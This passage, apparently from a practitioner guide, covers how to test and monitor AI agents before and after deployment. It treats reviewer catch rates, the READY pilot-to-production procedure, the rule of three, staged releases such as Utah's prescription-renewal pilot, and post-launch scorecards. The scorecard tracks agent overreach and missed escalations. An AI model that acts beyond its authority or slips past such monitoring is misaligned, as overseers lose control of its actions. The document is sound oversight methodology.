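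The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. When they reviewed the results, they often skimmed them, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. They also tended to give agents small tasks, which made close monitoring less necessary. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

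Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent can also make people worse at supervising it. People who leave routine decisions to an agent lose the practice they need to recognise a bad one, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The paper argues from earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, so it can't show how quickly refund staff would lose their skill. The retailer could find out by regularly asking staff to decide a few claims without seeing the agent's proposal.

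### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

The retailer can measure its own catch rate by hiding known errors among the real proposals. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. The errors should resemble ones the agent has made, such as applying the wrong returns rule or overlooking an earlier refund. The payment system must block the planted payments so that a missed error doesn't cost anyone money.

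The test also needs some proposals that look suspicious but are right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. Four measures cover most of what the retailer needs to know:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong proposals that staff flag / wrong proposals they review |
| False-alarm rate | Right proposals that staff reject / right proposals they review |
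| Correction rate | Flagged errors that staff put right / errors they flag |
| Review time per correction | Total review time / errors put right |

False alarms can cancel out much of the benefit of review. In the example at the start of this section, staff who catch half the errors correct 12 decisions per 1,000 requests. But they also review 176 correct proposals, and if they wrongly overturn 5% of those, they introduce about 9 errors. Overall accuracy is then 96.3%, barely better than with no review. Above a false-alarm rate of 6.8%, review does more harm than good. The harm is smaller if reviewers who doubt a proposal ask the customer for more evidence before overturning it.

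Signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish real signals from noise, combines the two rates in one figure:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. A reviewer who can't distinguish right from wrong proposals scores 0, however many they reject. Suppose Reviewer J catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms, and Reviewer K catches 80% with 30%. Reviewer K catches more, but has a d′ of 1.37 against Reviewer J's 1.64. On the 200 proposals in the example, Reviewer K would correct about 19 decisions and spoil 53. Neither measure includes what each error costs, so the retailer should still apply its cost weights.

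Correction needs its own measure because people sometimes notice an error but don't fix it, as in 4 of the 30 cases that Dissanayake and colleagues traced to that stage. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on food-assistance payments in the United States, in which AI flags errors and people correct them. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached their target, compared with 21 when reviewers corrected all of them. Raising the share of errors that the AI detected from 60% to 100% had the same effect, so fixing errors mattered as much as finding them in this simulation.

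Review time shows how much work each correction takes. If staff spend three minutes on each of the 4,000 monthly proposals, review takes 200 hours. If they catch half of the 480 errors, that is 50 minutes per corrected error. Faster review is an improvement only if staff still catch the same share of errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's work with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

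Reviewers can also miss a problem because the display leaves out the evidence for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists access to the relevant clues as a condition for noticing a problem. A reviewer who sees only "Pay $180 for a faulty coffee machine?" can't notice that the photo shows a toaster.

A planted test has two main weaknesses. The planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the retailer should report the catch rate for each type of error. Small tests are also imprecise. If staff catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%, which would put overall accuracy in the refund example between 96.9% and 97.5%.

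A second review of proposals that staff have approved can find real errors, but it takes much longer. If staff catch half the errors, about 6% of the approved proposals are still wrong, so an expert would have to recheck roughly 400 of them to find 25 errors.

The retailer should also plant errors among the cases that staff never see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this kind of test for AI companies, where less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. The test would measure the share of flaws, planted across everything the agents do, that neither automatic monitors nor people find. In the refund example, staff who catch half the errors they see catch only 12 of all 40, or 30%. The other 28 reach customers unless the retailer has another check, such as an accounts system that looks for duplicate payments.

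## How much evidence justifies moving from pilot to production?

Once managers have estimated how reliable the agent and its reviewers are together, they have to decide whether that is good enough to launch. They also have to allow for luck, because a pilot covers only a small sample of the cases the agent will face.

In September 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, published a procedure for deciding whether to move an agent from pilot to production, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Its designers, Chatrath and colleagues, tried it on agents that audit medical records. Scale AI gains if more companies test agents this way, but the procedure uses standard statistics.

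### How READY works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define success. For the invented refund agent, this might mean the right decision, the right amount and no skipped identity check.
2. Run the agent on representative cases. Record whether it succeeded on each one and how confident it was.
3. Use some of the cases, called development cases, to find the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target.
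4. Freeze the agent and the policy.
5. Test them on held-out cases, which nobody used in step 3.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem: choose the policy π that minimises C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y. C is the average cost per case, R is the share of cases that end correctly after any review, and Y is the target. In the simplest kind of policy, the agent decides alone when its confidence is at or above a threshold, and a person reviews the rest. Overall accuracy then has the same formula as in the previous section, in shorter form, and cost has a similar one:

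R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

C = agent cost + (1 − c) × review cost

where c is coverage, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it decides alone, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly.

Suppose the invented retailer wants 97% of requests decided correctly. The agent costs $0.50 per request, a review costs $5, and staff get 97% of reviewed requests right. On 1,000 development cases, the retailer finds:

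| Agent decides alone if its confidence is at least | Coverage | Accuracy alone | Overall accuracy | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no reviews) | 100% | 93% | 93.0% | $0.50 |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 95.2% | $1.00 |
| 90% | 70% | 98% | 97.7% | $2.00 |
| 95% | 50% | 99% | 98.0% | $3.00 |

The 90% threshold is the cheapest that meets the target, so the retailer freezes it and tests it on 1,000 held-out requests. The agent decides 700 of them alone and gets 681 right. Overall accuracy is 97.2%, so the agent appears to pass.

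READY also requires the lower end of a 95% confidence range to be at or above the target. With 19 errors in 700 decisions, the agent's true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be as low as 96.0%, which would make overall accuracy 96.3%. That is below the target, so the policy fails. The retailer could try the stricter 95% threshold, but it would need new held-out cases to test it.

### Why tuning and testing on the same cases flatters the agent

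Suppose the retailer's engineers write 20 versions of the agent's instructions and try each on the same 200 requests. Each version has a true accuracy of 90%, but luck moves the scores up or down by a couple of points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 94%. The engineers will pick that one, and it will score about 90% in production. Luck can also inflate the results of a confidence threshold if the engineers choose it based on those same requests.

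Held-out cases remove this advantage, but if an engineer reads the failures and changes the instructions in response, those cases become development cases for any later test. Running the same request five times doesn't provide five independent cases, because all five runs share that request's peculiarities.

It also helps to aim above the target during development. In the medical study, Chatrath and colleagues chose policies that beat the target by five percentage points on the development cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of these policies then qualified, compared with 46% of policies chosen without the margin. Luck in development explains only part of the difference. A policy whose true reliability was exactly on target would pass this kind of test only about one time in 20, so even a policy that nobody has overtuned needs a margin.

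### Sixteen agents and 750 medical audits

The audits come from the benchmark in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper also written largely by Scale AI staff. In each case, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes or no, or say that data is missing or that the case is medically ambiguous, and it states its confidence.

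Sixteen agents attempted all 750 cases. The researchers split the cases at random into 375 for development and 375 for qualification, and set a target of 76%. The comparison they emphasise is between two agents with almost the same accuracy:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, development cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination (AUROC), development cases | 0.60 | 0.68 |
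| Share of held-out cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated overall accuracy, held-out cases | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower 95% bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could decide more cases alone. In 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Claude Sonnet 5. *Introducing READY*, the company's announcement by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, wrongly describes such results as "opposite deployment verdicts", because both agents qualified.

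Fifteen of the 16 agents formally qualified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only by sending every case to a person. It used only five confidence levels, and no threshold that sent fewer cases to review met the development target. GLM-5.2, the agent that failed, sent 10.9% of cases to review. Its estimated accuracy was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it qualify, because they would have seen too few of its cases.

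The study's biggest weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. It assumes that 90% of reviewed cases would end correctly, and its confidence bound doesn't account for uncertainty in that figure. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on only about half of the cases it would have sent to review, so reviewers would have to correct roughly 80% of its errors to reach 90%. People did much worse in the coding experiments described earlier, although clinicians who redo an audit from scratch might do better.

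The gap between the two agents also depends on this assumption.

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that end correctly | GPT-5.4, share reviewed | Claude Sonnet 5, share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two agents would need almost the same amount of review. The researchers also picked this pair because the agents had similar accuracy but different discrimination, so the gap between them may not be typical. In another pair with equal accuracy, Qwen-3.7-Plus had better discrimination than MiniMax-M3 but needed more review (61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3), because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. A company should therefore compare agents at several targets.

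The amount of review required also depends on how success is defined. In 21.9% of runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it investigated the case, sometimes while reaching the right answer. Counting those runs as failures raised the required review to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. For two Gemini Flash agents, it rose from about 38% to 100%.

A target of 76% would be too low for many jobs. If the invented refund agent and its reviewers only just met it, they would decide 4,800 of 20,000 requests wrongly each month. Higher targets were barely achievable in this study. At 85%, every agent sent more than 90% of cases to a person, and no policy could exceed 90% accuracy because of the assumed quality of the reviews. The study demonstrates the method well, but it doesn't show that any of these agents is ready to audit medical records.

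READY also leaves legal, security and privacy questions to other processes. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes considering them in the same decision, along with whether the agent has an accountable owner in the organisation.

### The rule of three

Meeting an average target such as 97% is weak evidence that an agent avoids rare, severe errors. Even if a refund agent handles 1,000 pilot requests without sending a customer's data to a stranger, the true rate of such leaks could still be well above zero.

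If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a severe error is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a pilot of 1,000 cases has no severe errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the severe error rate is about 0.3%. At 100,000 requests a year, that rate would mean about 300 severe errors. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the pilot alone doesn't show that.

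Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to surgeons' reports of no complications from new keyhole operations. They recommended it for samples of more than 30.

Anyone who wants to support a very low rate needs a lot of cases:

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no severe error | Cases needed if one occurs | Cases needed with none, at 99% confidence |
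|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 46,000 |

As with error rates, n should count only the cases in which the error could have happened, so 400 refunds with no double payment support an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75%. The bound should also reflect how likely the checks were to detect an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before trusting a count of zero. If the retailer's checks would catch only half of all data leaks, 1,000 apparently clean cases support a bound of 0.6% rather than 0.3%.

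Few pilots will reach 30,000 carefully checked cases. It is usually better to make the worst errors impossible or limit their damage. If the refund agent can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, it can't leak the whole database, and the retailer can test that restriction directly. The rule of three is most useful for the errors that remain possible.

### When 1,000 cases count for fewer

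The rule fails if the cases are correlated, meaning an error in one makes errors in others more likely. Suppose the 1,000 requests cover only 50 products, with 20 requests each, and an agent that gets one request about a product wrong gets all 20 wrong. The pilot then contains only 50 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

Real correlation is usually weaker. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

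n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation within a group, from 0 to 1. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 requests are worth about 345, so the upper bound is about 0.9%.

Some errors happen together. If the payment system fails for an afternoon, the refund agent might pay 100 customers twice. A pilot in a month when the payment system never fails gives almost no evidence about this risk, however many requests it covers. Causing failures on purpose, as described earlier, gives better evidence. More generally, Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating confidence bounds by patient, customer or site when cases fall into such groups.

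A hand-picked pilot can leave out requests that the agent handles badly, and a larger sample picked the same way doesn't fix this. Suppose the project team left out orders paid partly with gift cards, which make up 10% of requests in production. If the agent makes a severe error on 5% of those orders, they alone produce an overall severe-error rate of 0.5%. The pilot's upper bound of 0.3% doesn't apply to production because the pilot excluded these orders.

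A random sample of incoming requests avoids this. The retailer can also include extra cases of a rare kind, then weight the results by how common each kind is. If it does neither, it should launch the agent only for the kinds of request it has tested. Even then, small groups give weak evidence. For example, 100 gift-card orders handled without an error show only that the error rate for such orders is likely below 3%.

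### Four stages of release

Each stage of a careful release exposes more people to the agent's mistakes, but can also reveal problems that earlier stages can't.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Wrong decisions, including on rare kinds of case | How customers answer the agent's own questions |
| Running without effect beside staff | Today's mix of cases, missing data, slow systems | Effects on customers and staff |
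| Limited live release | Customers' reactions, reviewers' habits, recovery from real faults | Rare errors, and strain from high volume |
| Wider release | Rarer errors, high volume, fraudsters who adapt | Errors that need conditions not yet met |

The retailer can replay thousands of old requests overnight at little cost, but the records contain only what customers told staff. If the agent asks for a photo that staff never requested, the retailer can't tell from the record what the customer would have sent. *TRIAGE*, a guide to testing medical AI, warns that tests on past data can greatly overestimate reliability in real use.

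In the second stage, often called shadow mode or a silent trial, the agent receives live requests but nobody acts on its decisions. Hospitals already test AI this way. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's output, so it could not influence their diagnoses. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can test an AI's speed, its compatibility with the data and its accuracy on incoming cases, but can't show directly whether the AI saves pathologists time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

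Shadow mode is harder with an agent than with a program that reads X-rays, because the agent takes actions. The retailer has to replace the real payment tool with one that returns a simulated receipt, so the trial can't test how the agent responds when a real payment times out. The customer is talking to a member of staff, so the agent can't steer the conversation.

A limited live release is the first real test of both the agent and the people who review its work. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends using this stage to compare the decisions, review times and serious errors of clinicians who work with the AI and those who work without it. The retailer could make the same comparison by sending a random 5% of requests to the agent and its reviewers.

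The rule of three can help decide how much to expand. After n cases with no severe errors, the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate is 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many cases, an error rate at that bound would produce about 3k severe errors on average. So before the invented retailer goes from 1,000 clean cases to 5,000 new ones, it should be able to afford about 15 severe errors, or $1,500 at $100 each. If a single error could leak the customer database, the retailer would have to block that leak before expanding at all.

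The managers should write down the criteria before each stage, because they will find reasons to excuse a failure once they have seen the results. For the invented refund agent, these might be:

| Stage | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 3,000 held-out requests | Lower bound on overall accuracy is at least 97% | The agent shows one customer another's data |
| Four weeks beside staff | The agent is at most one point less accurate than staff | More than 2% of requests fail for technical reasons |
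| Live on 5% of requests | No double payment in the first 600 refunds | A data leak, or a second double payment |
| Live on 25%, then on all | Error rates stay within the same limits | The same events as on 5% |

The figure of 600 refunds comes from the rule of three, since 3/600 is 0.5%. If one double payment occurs, the agent doesn't qualify for expansion, but the retailer can investigate and start a new count.

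Managers can stop a stage for safety at any time, but they should be more careful about ending it early because the results look good. If they check every week and expand as soon as the results meet the threshold, a mediocre agent has many chances to pass by luck. To avoid this, they should fix the number of cases in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

### A staged release in Utah

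In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which Doctronic's AI agent handles prescription renewals. It covers about 190 common drugs and can't issue new prescriptions or renew controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. According to Healthesystems, this phase covers the first 250 patients, and for the next 1,000, doctors check the agent's decisions after the renewals are sent. Fortune (2026) instead reports 250 renewals for each category of medication, which would be a much larger test.

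Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months of results. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of the agent's decisions not to renew and thought the rest were too cautious.

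The 91% is the better figure because the second review could only raise the score. If second doctors had also rechecked the approvals, they would probably have disagreed with some. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring evidence about the agent and its doctors together, but weaker evidence about the agent alone, since a doctor had to authorise every renewal. Disagreements between the doctors and the agent are more useful evidence, and the office says that none of those reported was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Even if doctors found no dangerous recommendations in 250 independent cases, the upper bound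 on the rate of dangerous recommendations would be 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 dangerous recommendations, which is a good reason to keep checking after the first phase.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state or Doctronic end the pilot at any time and for any reason, and requires monthly reports of how often doctors and the agent agree. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for its immediate suspension. Utah didn't suspend it, but after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. That pace is sensible given how little data there is.

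### Comparing the agent with what it replaces

An agent that decides 97% of requests correctly improves on staff who get 95% right, but makes things worse if staff already get 99% right. Using a fixed target can therefore mean rejecting an agent that would do better than staff or accepting one that would do worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the agent should need access to a patient's existing health record. It weighs the advantages of that access against the information available when renewals are routinely decided now, which is a fairer comparison than one with an ideal doctor who has read everything.

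The same comparison applies to the READY results. Sending every audit to a person would give 90% accuracy, assuming reviewed cases end correctly at that rate, while Claude Sonnet 5 with partial review reached an estimated 85.6%. Per 1,000 audits, partial review would save the hospital 704 reviews but get 44 more audits wrong, or one extra error for every 16 reviews saved. Partial review is therefore worthwhile only if an error costs less than about 16 reviews.

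Comparing an agent with staff takes fairly little work in shadow mode, because both decide the same requests. Suppose they both decide whether to pay the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 80. Experts need to judge only those 80, without knowing who made which decision, because where the agent and the staff agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If the agent is right on 45 and the staff on 35, the agent's accuracy is one percentage point higher. The 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points either way, so the staff could still be slightly better. The retailer also needs experts to judge a random sample of the agreements to learn how often both are wrong.

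Once the agent is live, each request goes either to the agent or to staff, so the comparison needs more cases. If both have a true accuracy of 96%, the retailer would need about 4,700 requests in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the agent is no more than one percentage point worse.

An agent that is as accurate as ten refund clerks can still be riskier, because the clerks make different mistakes, while a false story that fools the agent once may keep working. The retailer might therefore want the agent to be more accurate than its staff by some margin, or keep a daily limit on total refunds.

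The existing process may also be software. Suppose the retailer has a simple program that approves any claim under $20 from a customer with no earlier claims. The program can't read a photo, but it costs almost nothing to run, always treats identical claims the same way and is easy to test. The agent should take over those claims only if the money it saves by preventing wrong payments exceeds the added cost of running it and reviewing its work. Otherwise, the retailer can keep the program for small claims and give the agent the claims that need judgement.

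## Which measures should be tracked after launch?

Tests before launch cover one version of the agent, the requests customers were making then, and the staff who reviewed its work. All of these change, so the retailer in the invented example has to keep measuring its refund agent after launch. Many companies can't yet do this. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% could not measure the quality of their agents' output.

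### A scorecard for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent receives 20,000 requests a month. It decides 16,000 alone and sends 4,000 to staff with a proposed decision. The limits in this scorecard are invented too.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Frequency | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality: error rate | Wrong decisions | Unflagged cases audited | Random audit | Monthly | At 8 errors in 200, audit 400 more cases |
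| Decision quality: cost of errors | Cost of the wrong decisions | Unflagged cases audited | Random audit and cost weights | Quarterly | Above $2 a case, raise the confidence needed to act alone |
| Decision quality: wrong refusals | Valid claims refused | Refusals investigated in full | Random sample of refusals | Monthly | Above 5%, send refusals to staff |
| Execution safety: double payments | Refunds paid twice | Refunds paid | Payment records | Daily | At the second in a week, stop automatic retries |
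| Execution safety: skipped checks | Required checks skipped | Times a check was required | Trajectories, checked by software | Daily | Above 1%, block payment until the check is done |
| Execution safety: failed recovery | Errors handled wrongly | Errors encountered | Trajectories and planted faults | Monthly | Above 5%, send affected payments to staff |
| Bounded autonomy: overreach | Times it acted without authority | Cases where it should have asked or refused | Audits and planted test cases | Monthly | Above 2%, enforce the limit in software |
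| Bounded autonomy: missed escalation | Cases it should have passed to staff but didn't | Cases it should have passed to staff | Audits and planted test cases | Monthly | Above 5%, clarify the rule and retest |
| Bounded autonomy: coverage | Cases completed without review | All cases | Case log | Weekly | After a five-point jump, find the cause |
| Oversight: catch rate | Planted errors that staff flag | Planted errors they review | Planted-error test | Monthly | Below 80%, give each reviewer fewer cases |
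| Severe events | Every event | None | Alerts, complaints, audits | Immediately | Stop the agent and investigate |

Severe events are tracked as a count rather than a rate. The retailer shouldn't combine the measures into one readiness score, because good results on other measures must not offset a data leak.

The measures that need human judgement rely on samples, so they arrive more slowly than the ones software can check every day.

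The limits should come from the retailer's own results. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, a coalition that works on AI in healthcare, recommends setting limits from a local baseline and changing them as the mix of cases changes. Limits borrowed from elsewhere can have very little evidence to support them. For example, CHAI warns that the 5% and 8% limits for the share of callers who hang up on a scheduling agent do not appear in the study cited for them, which didn't measure hang-ups.

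### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

Complaints and alerts show only some of an agent's mistakes. A customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to complain, and a customer may give up if the agent refuses a valid claim. The retailer therefore needs to audit a random sample of the cases that led to no complaint or alert.

Suppose customers, staff and automatic alerts flag 500 of the 16,000 requests the agent decided alone, and 60 of those turn out to be wrong. Software then picks 200 of the other 15,500 at random, and experienced staff review them without seeing what happened afterwards. They find 4 errors, or 2%. At that rate, the unflagged requests would contain about 310 errors, so the flags would have caught only about 60 of 370 errors, or one in six.

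The audit is small, however, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%, so the number of unflagged errors could plausibly be from 120 to 780. If next month's audit finds 6 errors, the measured rate would rise from 2% to 3%, but this may be noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 3%, the retailer would need to audit about 3,800 cases each month. At 15 minutes a case, that is 950 hours of work a month instead of 50.

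Combining three months of audits is cheaper. With 12 errors in 600 cases, the interval narrows to between 1.1% and 3.5%, but the retailer learns of any change in the error rate later.

The retailer can also audit a larger share of expensive claims, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose 1,500 of the unflagged claims are for more than $50 and 14,000 are for less. Staff audit 100 of each and find 5 errors among the larger claims and 1 among the smaller ones. The error rate in the audit is 3%, but larger claims make up half of the audit and only about 10% of all unflagged claims. Weighting each group's error rate by its number of claims gives (1,500 × 5% + 14,000 × 1%) / 15,500 = 1.4%.

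Some decisions, such as a refund for a coat that hasn't reached the warehouse, can't be judged straight away. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists missing or late correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring AI. The retailer should count undecided cases separately and update the month's error rate when the answers arrive. If it leaves them out, the error rate will cover only the cases that are easy to judge.

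### When to respond

A limit has to be loose enough that chance rarely triggers it, but tight enough to catch a real problem. Suppose an alarm is triggered by eight or more errors in a monthly audit of 200 cases. If the true error rate is 2%, this will happen about one month in 20. If the rate doubles to 4%, it will happen in only 55% of months, so the alarm would miss the doubling almost half the time in the first month and would still miss it after two months one time in five.

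Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. If each of ten measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, and they are independent, the retailer will get at least one in about 40% of months. Managers who shut the agent down each time would soon start to ignore the alarms. It is better to start with a less drastic response, such as auditing 400 more cases, and change the agent's authority only if the problem persists. Severe events such as data leaks are an exception, because waiting to see whether the problem persists would risk another leak.

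### What makes earlier evidence out of date

Test results apply only to the arrangement that produced them. How much the retailer has to retest depends on what has changed.

| Change | Evidence it weakens | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Nearly everything, including confidence thresholds | Qualify the agent again on held-out cases, then repeat the limited release |
| New prompt | Decisions the prompt affects, sometimes in unexpected places | Rerun the fixed tests, then use new cases |
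| New or changed tool | Recovery from errors, and what the agent is able to do | List its possible actions again and plant faults |
| New returns policy | Answer keys and tests of the agent's limits | Rewrite both before testing |
| New mix of customers | Every average | Weight results by the new mix and test new kinds of case |

Replacing the model often causes trouble. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey in which the technology news site VentureBeat questioned people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a production system while keeping the software around it. Of those, 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model. The change was almost effortless for 13%, while 70% needed at least a few weeks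 of extra engineering. The survey did not ask why companies had changed models, and some may have accepted a weaker model because it was cheaper.

A change of scaffold may matter even more than a change of model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that results depend most on the scaffold and less on which leading model is used. Box now tests scaffolds and models together.

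Some companies also use a router, software that picks a model for each request, so the model can change without anyone at the company deciding to change it. The retailer should either keep the agent on one model or qualify the agent and router together, and it should record which model handled each request. The regular retests that Princeton recommends can also catch changes that a supplier makes with little notice.

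An agent's accuracy can fall because customers start making different requests. Suppose the refund agent is right on 99% of ordinary claims and 90% of claims involving gift cards. If gift-card claims rise from 10% to 30% of requests after Christmas, overall accuracy falls from 98.1% to 96.3%. The retailer can see the change in the mix of requests on the day it happens, weeks before an audit would show more errors. But tracking the mix won't reveal every change. If fraudsters invent a more convincing false story about kettles, the share of claims involving kettles may barely change.

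### Can automated checks approve a change?

A company could let software release any change to an agent that passes its tests. VentureBeat asked about this in three surveys in 2026. The June figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). July's sample size and failure rate come from a second-hand summary, Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut*.

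| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or plan some production changes on automated checks alone | About two-thirds | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass testing and then fail a customer | 50% | 49% | 61% |

The fall from 75% to 56% is probably too large to be sampling luck, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points either way for random samples of this size. But these were separate groups of volunteers, and the margin doesn't cover differences in who chose to answer. Plumb notes that more of August's respondents had the final say on AI purchases (53%, compared with 44% in July). The share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%, so the change in job roles doesn't explain the drop, though this comparison rests on fewer than 50 people in July and 75 in August.

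The percentages are also based on different groups of respondents. August's 56% excludes the 16% of respondents whose organisations had no autonomous agents; among all 140 respondents, the figure was 47%. If June's two-thirds included everyone, 47% is the fairer comparison. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that many companies are cautious, but weak evidence of a trend.

The 61% applies only to organisations that test before release, so it may not be a rise from July's 49%. It also counts a company with one failure in 100 releases the same as a company with one failure in two. Still, it shows that passing a test often isn't enough. Few respondents seemed to think it was enough. In July, only 13% said they trusted automated evaluation, although 75% allowed or planned to rely on it for some changes.

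Those positions are compatible if the changes are small. In August, 32% of respondents with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The retailer could let software approve a new greeting, which is easy to reverse, but require a person to approve a new model or a higher refund cap.

### Widening and narrowing the agent's authority

An agent should get more freedom if its results are good and less if they are bad. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 supported this idea of earned autonomy. Their joint guidance recommends using an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements, but finds that regulation lags behind this practice.

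Before an agent is given more authority, its record has to include the kind of decisions it would newly be allowed to make. If the retailer wants to raise the agent's cap from $100 to $150, thousands of good decisions on $40 kettles are weak evidence, because larger claims may attract more fraud. The agent already proposes a decision on each larger claim before staff approve it, and those proposals are better evidence. Staff may agree with them too readily, so some staff should decide a random sample of the larger claims without seeing the agent's proposals. If the agent does well, the retailer can raise the cap for one kind of claim at a time.

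Narrowing the range of requests the agent decides alone should usually be faster than widening it, because a needless review costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $100. Narrowing should also be limited to the kinds of requests that cause the errors. Suppose an audit finds that most errors involve gift cards, which make up 1,600 of the 16,000 requests the agent decides alone. Sending the gift card requests to staff for a month costs $8,000, while sending all 16,000 would cost $80,000.

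Even the smaller change raises the staff's workload by 40%, from 4,000 reviews to 5,600, and tired reviewers may catch fewer errors. The retailer should know in advance who will do the extra work, and measure the catch rate again once they have started.

Fewer gift-card errors reach customers after the change because staff now check those claims, not because the agent has improved, so a month with few errors is not a reason to reverse the change. The agent should get its authority back only after it does well on new gift-card cases.

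### How people can game these measures

Goodhart's law applies to readiness measures too, especially when a bonus or a wider release depends on them. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report called it a major challenge, and also raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easy to find. Wrong refusals are harder to count than double payments on this scorecard, so a busy team may gradually stop investigating refusals.

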